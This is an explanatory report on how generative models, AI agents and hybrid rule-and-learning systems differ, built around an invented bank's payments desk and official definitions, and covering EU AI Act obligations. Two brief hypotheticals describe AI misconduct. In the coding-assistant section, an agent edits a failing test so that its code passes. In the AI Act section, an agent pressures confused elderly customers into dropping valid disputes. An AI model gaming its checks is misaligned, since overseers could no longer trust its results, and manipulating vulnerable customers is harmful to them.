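# Generative AI, AI agents and hybrid rule-and-learning systems: what the terms mean and how each is overseen

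## What generative models, agents and hybrid systems are

Generative models, AI agents and hybrid systems are overlapping categories of artificial intelligence, and many products fit more than one. A generative model produces new content such as text, images or code. An agent chooses its own next steps towards a goal and acts through other software, for example by searching the web or sending a payment. A hybrid system combines rules that people wrote with components trained on data. People use these terms loosely. Darous (2026), in *Agentic AI*, an explainer from the French data protection authority, notes that one OECD report collected around ten definitions of agents and agentic AI.

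These differences matter most to the people who oversee such a system. An error in a draft may mislead its readers, but a system that issues a wrong refund has moved money before anyone reviews the decision.

An invented bank has a payments desk that handles disputed and suspicious payments. The bank could build the desk's software in three versions. In version A, a generative model drafts a summary of the case file, and a clerk reads the summary and decides what to do. In version B, an agent reads the file, queries the customer's accounts and issues refunds itself. In version C, a model gives each outgoing payment a fraud score, and written rules then hold or release the payment. Any figures given for the bank are also invented.

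### Models and systems

Each version of the desk is a system that contains a model. A model is a mathematical function that turns inputs into outputs. A computer fits its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it, also called weights) to data. A system is the whole product in use, made up of one or more models plus code, data, interfaces and access rights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, which combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software.

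The boundary between model and system is hard to draw in places. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) sorted the parts of a typical chatbot and counted as the model only the trained parameters and the architecture that uses them. The developer's standing instructions fall outside it, as does any database from which the system fetches documents. A filter that blocks harmful text could fall on either side, depending on whether it has trained parameters of its own.

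Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which the court distinguished between a model and the system built on it. The developers of AlienChat, a chat application, were convicted of producing obscene material. The court blamed them and not the underlying model, because components they had added at the system level had led the model to produce the material.

The power to act also belongs to the system. The bank could use the same language model in versions A and B. In version A, the model's text goes only to a clerk's screen. In version B, some of that text triggers refunds, because the bank's engineers connected the model to the payment software and gave it the access rights. The two versions differ in their authority, meaning what a system is technically able and permitted to change without further approval.

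### Rules and learned components

A rule is an explicit condition and consequence that a person wrote, such as "hold any payment above 5,000 euros to a new payee". Anyone at the bank can read that rule and work out that a payment of 5,001 euros to a new payee will be held. If the limit is too low, someone can change the number.

A learned component has no such text. To make a fraud model, the bank's engineers collect past payments, mark which ones were fraudulent, and run a training algorithm that adjusts the parameters until the model's scores fit those marks as closely as possible. The engineers don't specify that a first payment to a stranger at three in the morning is suspicious, but if past frauds share that pattern, the parameters will come to reflect it, along with patterns the bank doesn't want. Jurafsky and Martin's standard textbook, *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), gives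 the example of a language model that is trained on many sentences in which a professor is "he" and so learns to associate professors only with men.

The parameters are also far too numerous to read through, and they contain no numbered rules to look up. In *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, Aboulalaâ (2026) writes that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, and that two different sets of parameters can define the same model.

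A decision tree is a learned component if an algorithm picked its tests and cut-offs from data, even though it is a chain of if-then tests and looks just like a set of rules. The 5,000-euro limit, by contrast, remains a rule even if the manager who set it spent a week studying last year's losses.

Both rule-based systems and software agents are decades older than language models. ELIZA, a program from 1966, imitated a psychotherapist by matching and substituting patterns of text. According to Jurafsky and Martin, approaches using explicit symbols and rules dominated AI from about 1965 to the early 1990s. Darous traces agents back to Shakey, a 1960s robot, and to expert systems, which carried out specialised tasks with some autonomy.

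Chalkidis, Hershcovich and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid AI for Explainable and Accurate Conversational Agents in eGovernment*, credit older, rule-based legal software with perfect consistency and a record of where each conclusion came from. But translating statutes into code took immense effort, and the software failed on ambiguous input or on cases its builders had not foreseen. Language models handle untidy input much better.

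### How a language model generates text

A language model takes text and returns a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and a model's vocabulary typically holds around 100,000 of them, according to *Stochastic Dynamics of Generative AI* (2026). The software then picks one token in a separate step, which Aboulalaâ compares to throwing a dart at a line cut into pieces, each as long as its token's probability. The software adds the token to the text, feeds the longer text back into the model, and repeats.

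Jurafsky and Martin give an example that starts with the words "So long and thanks for". The first two rows below use their probabilities, and the third is invented to complete the phrase.

| Pass | Text fed to the model | Probabilities for the next token | Token drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | So long and thanks for | all 0.44, the 0.33, your 0.15, that 0.08 | all |
| 2 | So long and thanks for all | the 0.77, your 0.17, our 0.04, of 0.02 | the |
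| 3 | So long and thanks for all the | fish 0.90, help 0.06, support 0.04 | fish |

The loop ends when the model draws a special end-of-text token or the text reaches a maximum length, as *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) describes. The chance of getting exactly "all the fish" is the product of the three probabilities, 0.44 × 0.77 × 0.90, or about 0.30. About seven runs in ten would therefore produce something else from the same starting words. A clerk who asks version A for the same summary twice should expect two different texts.

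Developers can control how much the output varies. Inside the model, each token v first receives a raw score z(v), and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(z(v)/T) / Σ exp(z(u)/T), with the sum running over every token u in the vocabulary.

T is a setting called the temperature. At T = 1 the probabilities stay as in the table. Lowering T to 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the list to add up to one, so on the first pass "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.58 and "that" falls from 0.08 to 0.02. As T approaches zero, the model picks the most probable token every time.

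Most systems also delete the least probable tokens before the draw. Aboulalaâ shows that without this step, a text of 500 tokens will almost certainly contain at least one implausible token, even if such tokens together hold only 3 per cent of the probability at each step. The model will then build the rest of the text on that mistake.

The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, an algorithm runs the model over billions of tokens of existing text, compares its predictions with the actual next token, and adjusts the parameters to make that token more probable. Later stages train the model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer.

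Aboulalaâ concludes that nothing in the training objective refers to the world, so a high probability means that a sentence is typical, not that it is correct. This is strictly true of pretraining, but Jurafsky and Martin describe a later stage that rewards right answers to problems in mathematics or logic, where someone can check them. A summary of a bank customer's complaint has no answer key, and version A could write one that reads perfectly but gives the wrong date for when the customer reported her card stolen.

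The fraud model in version C is a predictive model. It takes in the details of one payment and returns one score, such as 0.87. It does no random sampling and runs no loop, and the same payment will normally get the same score until someone changes the model. The bank can later compare the score with what happened to the payment. A language model is also a predictor, and only repeated sampling turns its predictions into new text.

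Image generators mostly use another method, called diffusion. They start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture remains.

### The agent loop

A language model on its own only outputs text. To make an agent, developers connect the model to a program that treats some of that text as requests to use tools. A tool is software, such as a search engine or a payment system, that a model can call to fetch information or change something.

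Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains how Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, works. The program sends the model a prompt containing the user's request and a description of the available tools. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call. If it returns a request, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The program repeats these steps until the model returns a message without a tool call, which could take hundreds of calls.

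In version B of the payments desk, the loop might run like this:

1. A customer writes that a shop charged her twice for the same 40-euro purchase. The program puts her complaint into the prompt, together with the bank's instructions and descriptions of three tools: one reads case files, one queries accounts and one issues refunds.
2. The model outputs a short plan and a request to read the case file.
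3. The program fetches the file and adds it to the prompt.
4. The model outputs a request to query the account. The result shows two charges of 40 euros, a minute apart.
5. The model outputs a request to refund 40 euros. The program sends the money and adds the confirmation to the prompt.
6. The model outputs a message telling the customer about the refund, and the loop ends.

Nobody at the bank wrote down this order of steps. If the account had shown only one charge, the model's next output might have been a question to the customer. Anthropic's developer guide *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents from workflows on this basis. In a workflow, a person fixes the order of the model and tool calls in code. If the bank's engineers had programmed the desk to read the file, check the account and refund any duplicate charge, always in that order, they would have built a workflow, even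 if a language model did the reading.

Version B is plausible. The same guide describes customer support as a promising use for agents and mentions refunds among the actions they can take. It also warns that errors can compound, because each step builds on earlier results. If the model misreads the account at step 4, the refund at step 5 will be wrong too.

Bolin also points out that an agent's output includes whatever it changes, and that these changes are often the main output. This matters for oversight. The closing message to the customer is generated text like any other, so someone has to check the ledger to find out whether 40 euros really left the bank.

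### A score followed by a rule

Version C is the simplest kind of hybrid. The fraud model gives each incoming payment a score between 0 and 1. Under two written rules, the desk holds any payment that scores above 0.80 and any payment above 5,000 euros to a new payee. All other payments go through.

A 60-euro payment to a familiar payee is stopped because the model scores it 0.91. The rules stop a 7,200-euro payment to a new payee even if its score is only 0.12. Explaining the desk's behaviour therefore requires both the model and the rules.

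The cut-off of 0.80 is also a rule, because a person chose it. Raising it to 0.90 would let more payments through without changing the model. If the engineers retrain the model, its scores may shift, and the desk will then hold different payments even though the written rules haven't changed.

This arrangement is common outside banking. Sun and colleagues mention recommendation systems in which a learned model estimates what a customer likes and business rules, such as paid promotions, determine what the customer sees. Other hybrids divide the work differently. For example, Chalkidis and colleagues use a language model to interpret citizens' questions and a set of logical rules to draw the conclusions.

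### Why one system can be all three

The three terms describe different aspects of a system. "Generative" refers to what the system produces, "agent" to who chooses the steps, and "hybrid" to what the parts are made of. Knowing that one term applies to a system does not show whether the others do.

Version A is generative but not an agent, because the bank's code and the clerk determine what happens next. Version C is a hybrid that generates no content and follows a fixed order. Version B fits two of the labels, because it is an agent in which a generative model makes the choices. In its guidance on the EU's AI Act, the European Commission similarly says that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model, one able to perform a wide range of tasks, and will itself count as an AI system.

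Now suppose the bank adds a line of code to version B that blocks any refund above 200 euros until a clerk approves it. A written rule and a learned model then both shape the result, so the desk is a hybrid as well as a generative system and an agent.

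## How to tell which kind of system you have

Because the three labels overlap, picking a single one from a list throws information away. It works better to ask four questions about the system, in this order, and to keep every answer:

1. What produces the output: a generative model, a predictive model, written rules or a mixture?
2. Does code or a model choose the next step?
3. What can the system change outside itself?
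4. Where can written rules set or override the result?

The questions concern the whole system, not just the model inside it. In *Mind the Gap*, a comparison of official definitions of agentic AI, Osmond and Jego (2026) point out that even a small, older model has a great deal of agency once engineers run it in a loop and let it write to a database.

### What evidence answers each question

Design documents show what produces the output, so they should name every model and every set of written rules in the system. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), by Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, lists the parts an agentic system could have: an application the user sees, one or more agents, one or more language models, local and remote services, connections to outside tools, storage for short-term and long-term memory, and support services such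 as access control and the tracing of actions. A reviewer can use this list to record which parts are present and who supplies each one.

The output to trace is the one that leaves the system. In version C of the bank's payments desk, that output is the held or released payment, not the fraud score.

To find out whether code or a model chooses the next step, the reviewer should read the program that calls the model and check whether it runs a fixed sequence of steps or a loop that continues until the model's output ends it. Buyers often can't see the code, so logs are the next best evidence. The bank could pull the logs of twenty varied complaints and compare the order of the tool calls. If a short list of branches can't explain how the order varies, a model is probably choosing the steps. Logs can mislead, though, because a workflow with many branches will also look varied, and an agent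 that handles twenty simple duplicate charges may take the same three steps every time.

The tool list and the access rights together show what the system can change. A reviewer who looks only at the tool list could miss changes that the access rights allow. For example, none of version B's three tools can edit a customer's address, but the program might run under a staff account that can.

Information that leaves the organisation also counts. The AEPD treats every call to an internet service as a partial output of the system. The user never sees this output, but it may contain personal data. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, found that the data and tools available to an agentic system affect how data protection law applies to it.

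It is easier to list a system's written rules than to find out where each one is set. The bank might put "never refund more than 200 euros" in the instructions that version B's model receives, or its engineers might build the same limit into the payment software. A limit in the instructions only influences the model's output, so the model may still request 250 euros. If the limit is in the payment software, it blocks the refund whatever the model requests. To find out which the bank has, an engineer can send a refund request for 201 euros from the agent's account, in a copy of the system with no real money, and check the log for a refusal.

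### Where a workflow ends and an agent begins

The question about the next step is the hardest to answer, because a model can control a little of a program or nearly all of it. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) sets out five levels of control, each with a line or two of example code. Its four authors work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The right-hand column below applies the levels to the payments desk.

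| Level | What the model decides | At the payments desk |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about the program's flow | The model drafts a summary and the code displays it |
| Router | Which of several prepared paths the program takes | The model sorts a complaint as "fraud" or "billing", and the code runs the matching path |
| Tool call | Which function to run and with what inputs | The model requests one account query and picks the dates to search |
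| Multi-step agent | Which functions to run, when, how, and whether to continue | The model reads, queries and refunds until it judges the case finished |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | The model writes its own program to search the accounts, and runs it |

Version A is a simple processor and version B is a multi-step agent. A router is a workflow, because a person wrote both paths the model picks between. A system that makes one tool call per request is a borderline case, but it's reasonable to record it as a workflow with one step that the model chooses.

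The clearest dividing line is whether the model controls if the program continues. When it doesn't, a tester can list the possible sequences of steps. A router with two paths, for example, has two. An agent that makes ten calls in a row, choosing from three tools each time, has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible tool sequences. Testers won't try them all, and the inputs to each call can also vary.

Other authorities define agents more loosely. The AEPD says an agent's plan can range from a rigid coded sequence to one the model decides as it goes, so some systems it calls agents would be workflows here. Spain's open data portal, datos.gob.es (2026), follows UK government guidance in saying that an agentic system decides at least part of its path during execution, which a router arguably does too.

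Osmond and Jego object to sliding scales altogether. They argue that a system becomes agentic when its builders replace a single pass through a model with a loop that has access to tools, a change in structure rather than degree. This is a fair criticism of phrases such as "varying levels of autonomy" in the EU's AI Act, which give a reviewer nothing to look for. It is weaker against Mitchell and colleagues, whose levels are themselves differences in program structure.

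### Three scales that measure different things

The scale in the table measures a model's control over the program. France's digital council, CIANum, in *Les intelligences artificielles à l’heure de la vague agentique* (2026), describes five degrees of autonomy that depend on the technology and on human approval as well:

1. Simple automation follows predefined rules, as in software that types invoice data into a form, or cruise control in a car.
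2. Intelligent automation can extract data or analyse documents, for example by reading the text in a scanned receipt.
3. Agentic workflows alternate between automated tasks and human approval. In the council's example, one agent collects a bank customer's identity documents, another verifies them, a third prepares a credit decision, and a person then approves the whole.
4. Semi-autonomous agents take the initiative and prepare decisions for a person to approve, such as staffing plans for a hospital that expects a surge of patients.
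5. Fully autonomous agents learn continuously, set their own goals and run from end to end without approval. The council wrote in February 2026 that no system had reached this level.

Version B falls between the fourth and fifth degrees on this scale. It goes beyond the fourth because it issues refunds without approval, but it falls short of the fifth because the bank gave it its goal and its model doesn't learn from one case to the next. Many agents on sale today would also fall between the two.

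A third scale depends only on what the person does. *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, an OECD working paper from February 2026, describes four levels of "action autonomy", according to the trade publication PPC Land. At the lowest level, the system recommends an action and a person decides whether to take it. At the second, called prior approval, the system proposes an action and carries it out only if a person approves. At the third, called supervision with intervention, the system acts unless a person stops it. At the highest level, the system acts with no human involvement.

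This scale handles version B if the bank applies it to each action separately, because a single rating for the whole desk would hide differences between actions. For example, if the payment software sends refunds above 200 euros to a clerk, a 40-euro refund has the highest level of action autonomy, while a 300-euro refund needs prior approval.

Researchers also disagree about which systems on these scales deserve concern. Mitchell and colleagues argue that risk to people rises as users cede control, and they oppose building agents at the top level of their scale. Osmond and Jego worry more about the middle levels. They argue that if regulators reserve the term "agentic AI" for the upper levels, a single agent that plans and carries out many steps with tools could fall outside the rules, even though it already has the loop and the tools that create the risk.

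### What regulators and researchers mean by "agent"

A supplier, a regulator and an auditor can each use "AI agent" in an established sense and still mean different systems. *The Term ‘Agent’ Has Been Diluted* (Bent, 2025) attributes this to research fields that each adapted the word to their own needs. Bent adds that, with language models, "agent" and "agentic" became interchangeable and came to cover a range of systems. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) reports that Singapore's government acknowledges in its framework for agentic AI that there is no consensus on what an agent is.

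The OECD's working paper is the broadest attempt to clarify the definitions. PPC Land reports that it compared 18 sources, while Darous counted about ten definitions in it. All 18 sources mention objectives and outputs, and the outputs are usually actions. Most also mention autonomy. Influence on the environment and the ability to adapt come up often, but only four sources mention data or input.

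The OECD drew two definitions from these and repeats them in its summary, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*. AI agents perceive and act on their environment with some autonomy, using tools as needed to reach specific goals and adapt to changing inputs. Agentic AI generally means several coordinated agents that divide tasks and pursue complex objectives over longer periods with little supervision.

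Other organizations disagree with the OECD about whether an agent needs a language model and whether "agentic AI" means several agents working together.

| Source | Does it require a language model? | Does "agentic AI" mean several agents? |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | No | Generally yes |
| European Data Protection Supervisor | Not stated, but all its examples use one | Yes |
| ICO (UK) | Not for an agent; for agentic AI, yes, or a similar large model | No |
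| AEPD (Spain) | Yes | No, one is enough |
| CIANum (France) | No, other AI models count | No, it uses one definition for both terms |
| Sapkota and colleagues | Yes in the definition, no in an example | Yes |

The last row refers to *AI Agents vs. Agentic AI* (Sapkota, Roumeliotis and Karkee, 2025), an academic review that both CIANum and Darous draw on. The review describes AI agents as single systems driven by large language or image models, and agentic AI as several specialised agents that divide a goal among themselves. Yet its example of an AI agent is a smart thermostat, which keeps a room at a set temperature, may learn the household's schedule and doesn't need a language model. According to PPC Land, the OECD paper instead uses a thermostat as an example of something that operates independently but can't reason about goals.

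CIANum, the French council, has the same difficulty. It defines an agent as a program that relies on AI models to make decisions or carry out actions, but the lowest degree on its scale includes cruise control, which follows predefined rules.

The ICO distinguishes agents from agentic AI. In computing, it says, an agent is any software that carries out tasks with some degree of automation, such as a program that reorders stock. It uses "agentic AI" for systems in which developers connect a large language model, or another large general-purpose model, to tools, databases and memory. The AEPD's definition of an agent requires a language model, although a footnote in its guide quotes an international standard that defines an agent as an automated entity that senses its environment and acts to achieve its objectives.

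Institutions disagree on whether agentic AI must involve several agents. The ICO's definition has no such requirement, and the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* refers to "one or multiple" agents. Darous therefore overstates the agreement in concluding that institutions generally define agentic AI as a system of several agents coordinated by large models. So does a policy paper from the French computing institute, Inria (2026), which lists coordination among several agents as common to the definitions it compares. Osmond and Jego call the European Data Protection Supervisor's version of the requirement technically inaccurate, because a single system that pursues a goal with tools already does what makes agents distinctive.

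Because Version B is a single agent, a manager who read only the European supervisor's definition could conclude that advice on "agentic AI" doesn't concern the payments desk, even though the agent sends out money by itself. It is safer to check what the term means in a document before deciding that the document doesn't apply.

The number of agents is still worth recording. The AEPD notes that each agent in a system with several may have its own tasks, tools and degree of autonomy, so the reviewer has to answer the questions about next steps and outside changes for each agent.

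### Five hard cases

#### A chatbot with web search

A chatbot that can search uses a generative model to write its answers, but whether it is a workflow or an agent depends on what controls the search. If code runs a search for every question and pastes the results into the prompt, the chatbot is a workflow. Similarly, datos.gob.es says that systems that fetch documents to improve an answer still mainly produce content. If the model decides whether to search, reads the results and searches again with new words, it controls the loop, and the chatbot is an agent.

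Some would resist that label because the chatbot only reads. Darous quotes an Inria article that uses "agentic AI" only for autonomy in action, not for access to information. But Singapore's framework lists web search as an example of an action, and Sapkota and colleagues present ChatGPT with web search as a prominent example of a tool-using agent. The question about outside changes makes this disagreement less important. Under either label, the chatbot can't alter anyone's records, but its search terms leave the organisation and may contain a customer's name.

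#### A fixed document pipeline that calls a language model

Suppose a company's code opens each incoming invoice, has a language model extract the supplier, date and amount, and writes them to the accounts database. The model generates the values, but the code determines every step, so this is a generative workflow, not an agent. On the Hugging Face scale, it is a simple processor.

The pipeline can still change the company's accounts, which the chatbot can't. If the model misreads 1,400 euros as 14,000, the wrong amount goes into the accounts. A workflow can therefore have more authority than an agent. If the company adds a written rule that rejects any invoice whose amount differs from the purchase order, that rule can override the model, and the pipeline becomes a hybrid.

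#### A coding assistant that runs tests

A coding assistant is an agent if it uses a generative model to write code and also decides which file to change, when to run the tests, what to do about a failure and when to stop. An assistant that only completes the line a programmer is typing is not an agent, even if it uses the same model and has the same brand name. The Stack Overflow developer survey, which the OECD uses for its adoption figures, also counts people who use agents separately from those who use AI only for autocompletion or as a "copilot".

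What the assistant can change depends on where it runs and whose credentials it has. If it runs in a sealed-off copy of the project, it can damage only that copy, but with a programmer's own credentials it may be able to publish software.

The tests are written rules in the sense that each states a condition the code must meet. They override the model's output only if separate software rejects code that fails them and the assistant can't change that software. The whole system is then a hybrid. Without that barrier, a failed test only gives the model more text to work with, and the model could respond by editing the test.

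The Hugging Face scale is also ambiguous about this case. In its table, the top level covers any model that creates and executes new code, which includes this assistant. But in the text, Mitchell and colleagues define full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", and an assistant inside a sealed-off copy doesn't meet that definition.

#### A rules-only robot vacuum

A simple robot vacuum turns when its bumper touches a wall and returns to its dock when the battery runs low. Engineers wrote both responses, and the machine has no learned component. It acts on the world and its path depends on the furniture, but each turn follows a written rule.

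Darous counts robot vacuums among the early agents, and the international standard in the AEPD's footnote would cover them too. At its broadest, the term "agent" can even include automatic email replies, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Minding Mindful Machines*. The AEPD's own definition excludes the vacuum because it has no language model. By the four questions, the vacuum is a rule-based machine, an agent only in the older sense, and neither generative nor hybrid. It becomes a hybrid if the manufacturer adds a trained camera model that recognises cables and a rule to steer around them.

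#### An agent whose payments pass through a rule check

If version B also has a check in the payment software that holds any refund above 200 euros for a clerk, the desk is generative, an agent and a hybrid, and the record should include all three.

The reviewer still has to find out how much the rule covers. A limit of 200 euros per refund does not stop the agent from sending three refunds of 150 euros to the same customer. If the engineers attached the check only to refunds, it also does not limit any separate tool the agent has for goodwill credits. The reviewer should therefore go through the tool list and mark which rule applies to each tool that can move money, and to what amount.

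The table below shows the results for all five cases. Each row assumes the basic version of the system, and the last column lists what would change the answer.

| System | What produces the output | What chooses the next step | What it can change outside itself | Rules that can override the result | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with web search | Generative model | Model, if it controls repeated searches | Nothing, but search terms leave the organisation | None | Generative; an agent with read-only tools. A workflow if code runs every search |
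| Fixed document pipeline | Generative model | Code | Entries in the accounts database | None | Generative workflow. A hybrid if a rule can reject entries |
| Coding assistant that runs tests | Generative model | Model | Files, and anything its credentials allow | None | Generative agent. A hybrid if failed tests block a release |
| Rules-only robot vacuum | Written rules | Code | Its position and the floor | Rules determine everything | Rule-based machine; an agent only in the older sense |
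| Agent with a payment check | Generative model, then a rule | Model | Customers' money | Limit on each refund | Generative, agent and hybrid |

### When the label on the product is wrong

Product names are poor evidence for any of the four answers. The ICO warns that marketing terms can differ from those in the scientific literature, and it has seen the name "AI agents" used for chatbots that have a language model but no outside tools. Mitchell and colleagues also found the name applied to a range of products, from customer support systems that take many steps to products that give one response to one prompt, for which they cite a Microsoft announcement.

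"Conversational agent" is a particularly unhelpful name because, as Darous points out, people use it both for the simplest chatbots and for systems that can operate other software. Its use also changes with fashion. People used to call Siri and Alexa "voice assistants" and now often call similar products "conversational agents", although users can do much the same things with them.

A supposed agent with an empty tool list is only a chatbot. If the supplier does list tools, a buyer can ask for a log of every model output and tool call, in order, from one finished task, and for the code or diagram that shows what ended the task. A supplier who sells rules as AI will have trouble answering when asked which component was trained and on what data.

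Labels can also understate what a system does. The first ChatGPT, in November 2022, was only a language model with a chat window. According to Darous, it gained web browsing in March 2023, a standard way to connect to other companies' applications in June 2025, and a protocol for purchases that September. These additions changed the answers to the questions about next steps and outside changes, though the product kept its name. A company that classified it as a text generator in 2022 and never checked again would now have the wrong classification in its records.

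Some agents never appear in those records. The AEPD's guide calls this "BYOAgentic", which PPC Land explains as employees setting up agentic workflows through no-code tools, outside the organisation's formal controls. No supplier's brochure or design document will describe such a system, so the bank is more likely to find it by listing the outside applications that have permission to use staff mailboxes, files and payment accounts, and asking the account holders what each one does.

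## Which legal rules each label brings in

A label such as "agent" rarely determines by itself which laws apply to a system. Osmond and Jego found no widely adopted, binding definition of agentic AI in any major treaty, statute or regulation. Which existing laws apply depends on how the software produces its output, what it is for, and whether a person makes the final decision. The answers to the four questions in the previous section supply most of these facts, but not the system's purpose. A reviewer should record the purpose separately, because under EU law it often matters more than the design.

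### What the EU counts as an AI system

Article 3(1) of the EU's AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". An output could be a decision, a recommendation, a prediction or a piece of content. The system must have some autonomy, it may adapt after deployment, and its outputs must be able to influence physical or virtual environments. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide this definition into seven elements and explain each one.

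Six of the seven elements of the definition exclude very little software. All software runs on machines, and nearly all of it has an objective, produces an output and affects some data. Autonomy requires only some independence from human control, so a program that takes typed input and works out a result by itself meets this requirement. Adaptation is optional because the definition uses the word "may", so a fraud model that never changes after training can still qualify.

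The remaining element is inference, which the Commission calls indispensable. Recital 12, an explanatory passage at the front of the Act, excludes systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". It counts as inference both machine learning, in which software learns from data, and logic- and knowledge-based approaches, in which software reasons from knowledge that people have encoded. According to the Commission, "infers how" refers to how developers build a system, so a model with fixed parameters still meets the legal test for inference.

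The guidelines illustrate both sides of the line:

| Example | AI system? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud detection trained on labelled transactions | Yes | It learned from labelled data |
| Early expert system for medical diagnosis | Yes | It reasons from knowledge that doctors supplied |
| Database query for everyone who bought a product last month | No | Basic data processing under fixed rules |
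| Chess program that searches ahead with a hand-written scoring formula | No | Classical heuristics, with no need to learn from data |
| Forecast that always predicts the historical average price | No | Simple prediction |
| Learned model that speeds up a physics simulation | No | It only improves the computation |

### Where the line between rules and AI breaks down

The medical expert system and the chess program are hard to tell apart. The chess program searches possible moves and replies, scores the resulting positions with a formula that people wrote, and picks the move that leaves it best off against the strongest reply. The Commission excludes such a program in paragraph 48 because it applies predefined rules and can assess positions without first learning from data. But paragraph 39 includes expert systems that apply "predefined rules" to new situations "instead of learning from data",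 and lists search methods among the AI techniques. A formula for scoring chess positions also fairly clearly encodes expert knowledge.

The absence of learning therefore can't explain why one program is covered and the other isn't. Paragraph 55 makes the distinction less clear because it mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how they differ from the diagnostic systems in paragraph 39.

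One reading keeps most of the line by separating programs that carry out a written instruction on each case from programs that combine many pieces of encoded knowledge to reach a conclusion nobody wrote down. The bank's rule "hold any payment above 5,000 euros to a new payee" is the first type because its author wrote both the condition and the result. A diagnostic system might use one rule to get from symptoms to a suspected infection, a second to get from the infection and a recent journey to a likely disease, and a third to pick a test. No single rule connects the symptoms to the test. The guidelines support this reading where they describe basic data processing as working without "logic-based inference". But it still puts the chess program on the wrong side, because nobody wrote down its moves either.

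The line between AI systems and other software is reliable for a single payment limit or a trained fraud model, but not for a large engine that chains hundreds of hand-written rules. The guidelines won't settle such a case, because they aren't binding and don't allow any automatic determination. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

This doubt matters little for most companies, because the Commission expects that the vast majority of AI systems will face no requirements under the Act. The Act's requirements cover banned practices, listed high-risk uses and a few situations in which people need to know that they are dealing with AI. A company with a large rule engine needs a legal opinion if the engine does something in these categories, such as deciding who gets a loan, but probably not if it only routes parcels around a warehouse.

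### What this means for hybrids

Recital 12 excludes systems whose rules come "solely" from people, so most hybrid systems are not excluded. Version C of the payments desk, for example, has two written rules and a fraud model trained on labelled transactions. Because the model learned from those transactions, it infers, and the desk falls within the definition despite its written rules.

The rules do change what kind of output the desk produces. A fraud score is a prediction, but the guidelines treat an output that takes effect without human intervention as a decision. Once a rule holds the payment automatically, the desk as a whole therefore produces decisions.

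If the bank removed the fraud model and kept only the 5,000-euro limit, the desk would fall outside the definition. It would probably also fall outside if the bank replaced the model with a rule to hold any payment more than ten times the customer's average. Such a system resembles a hybrid because the average comes from data, but the Commission excludes both simple averages and fixed rules. The citizens' advice system, in which a language model interprets the question and logical rules draw the conclusion, falls inside the definition because of the language model alone.

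### General-purpose models and agents

The AI Act has a second set of duties for general-purpose AI models. The Act defines these as models that display significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. The language models in versions A and B would normally qualify. The fraud model in version C doesn't qualify because it does only one task.

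These duties apply to the model's provider, the party that develops it and places it on the market. The provider must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for those risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and secure the model. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can designate others. Using such a model does not by itself give the bank any of these duties.

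Agents come under both sets of rules. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an answer on its AI Act help desk, explains that the definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model cover agents, which are not a separate category. In version B, the supplier of the language model therefore has the duties for models, and the refund agent built on it must meet the rules for systems.

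According to the same answer, the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerabilities are particularly relevant to agents. An agent that pressed confused elderly customers into dropping valid disputes could breach both, even if nobody at the bank had asked it to. The model's level of autonomy and its use of tools can also be decisive when the Commission considers whether it carries systemic risk, so what people build with a model can increase its supplier's duties. The Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary.

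Osmond and Jego doubt that this framework fits. The Act distinguishes a system's provider from its deployer, the party that uses it. In their view, this distinction no longer holds if a deployer takes a freely available model, runs it in a loop and connects it to a live database, because the deployer has then created the system's agency. The Act partly resolves this. A company that develops a system and puts it into service under its own name counts as its provider, even if it is the only user. A bank that builds version B itself is therefore both provider and deployer.

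Their objection is stronger when suppliers sell agents half-finished. If a supplier sells the loop and the bank chooses the tools, each can blame the other when the model's misreading combines with an overly broad access right. Osmond and Jego also point out that the Act relies on a fixed "intended purpose", while an agent works out steps that its developer could not have foreseen. Version B's purpose, resolving payment disputes, stays fixed, but the bank can't list in advance every way the agent might pursue it.

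### When the EU duties start

An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744), changed the compliance dates. The law firm Cooley reports that it appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later. Compliance calendars from before then probably still show high-risk duties starting in August 2026, which is now wrong.

| Date | What applies from then | At the payments desk |
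|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The definition of an AI system and the first banned practices | All three versions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models | The supplier of the language model in A and B |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties under Article 50 | A and B |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the stand-alone uses listed in Annex III | None, unless the purpose changes |
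| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI built into products under EU safety law, such as medical devices | None |

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, adds that the amendment clarifies a grace period for systems already on the market when the rules start to apply to them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists changes that are already in force despite the delay, including new banned practices and a larger enforcement role for the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body.

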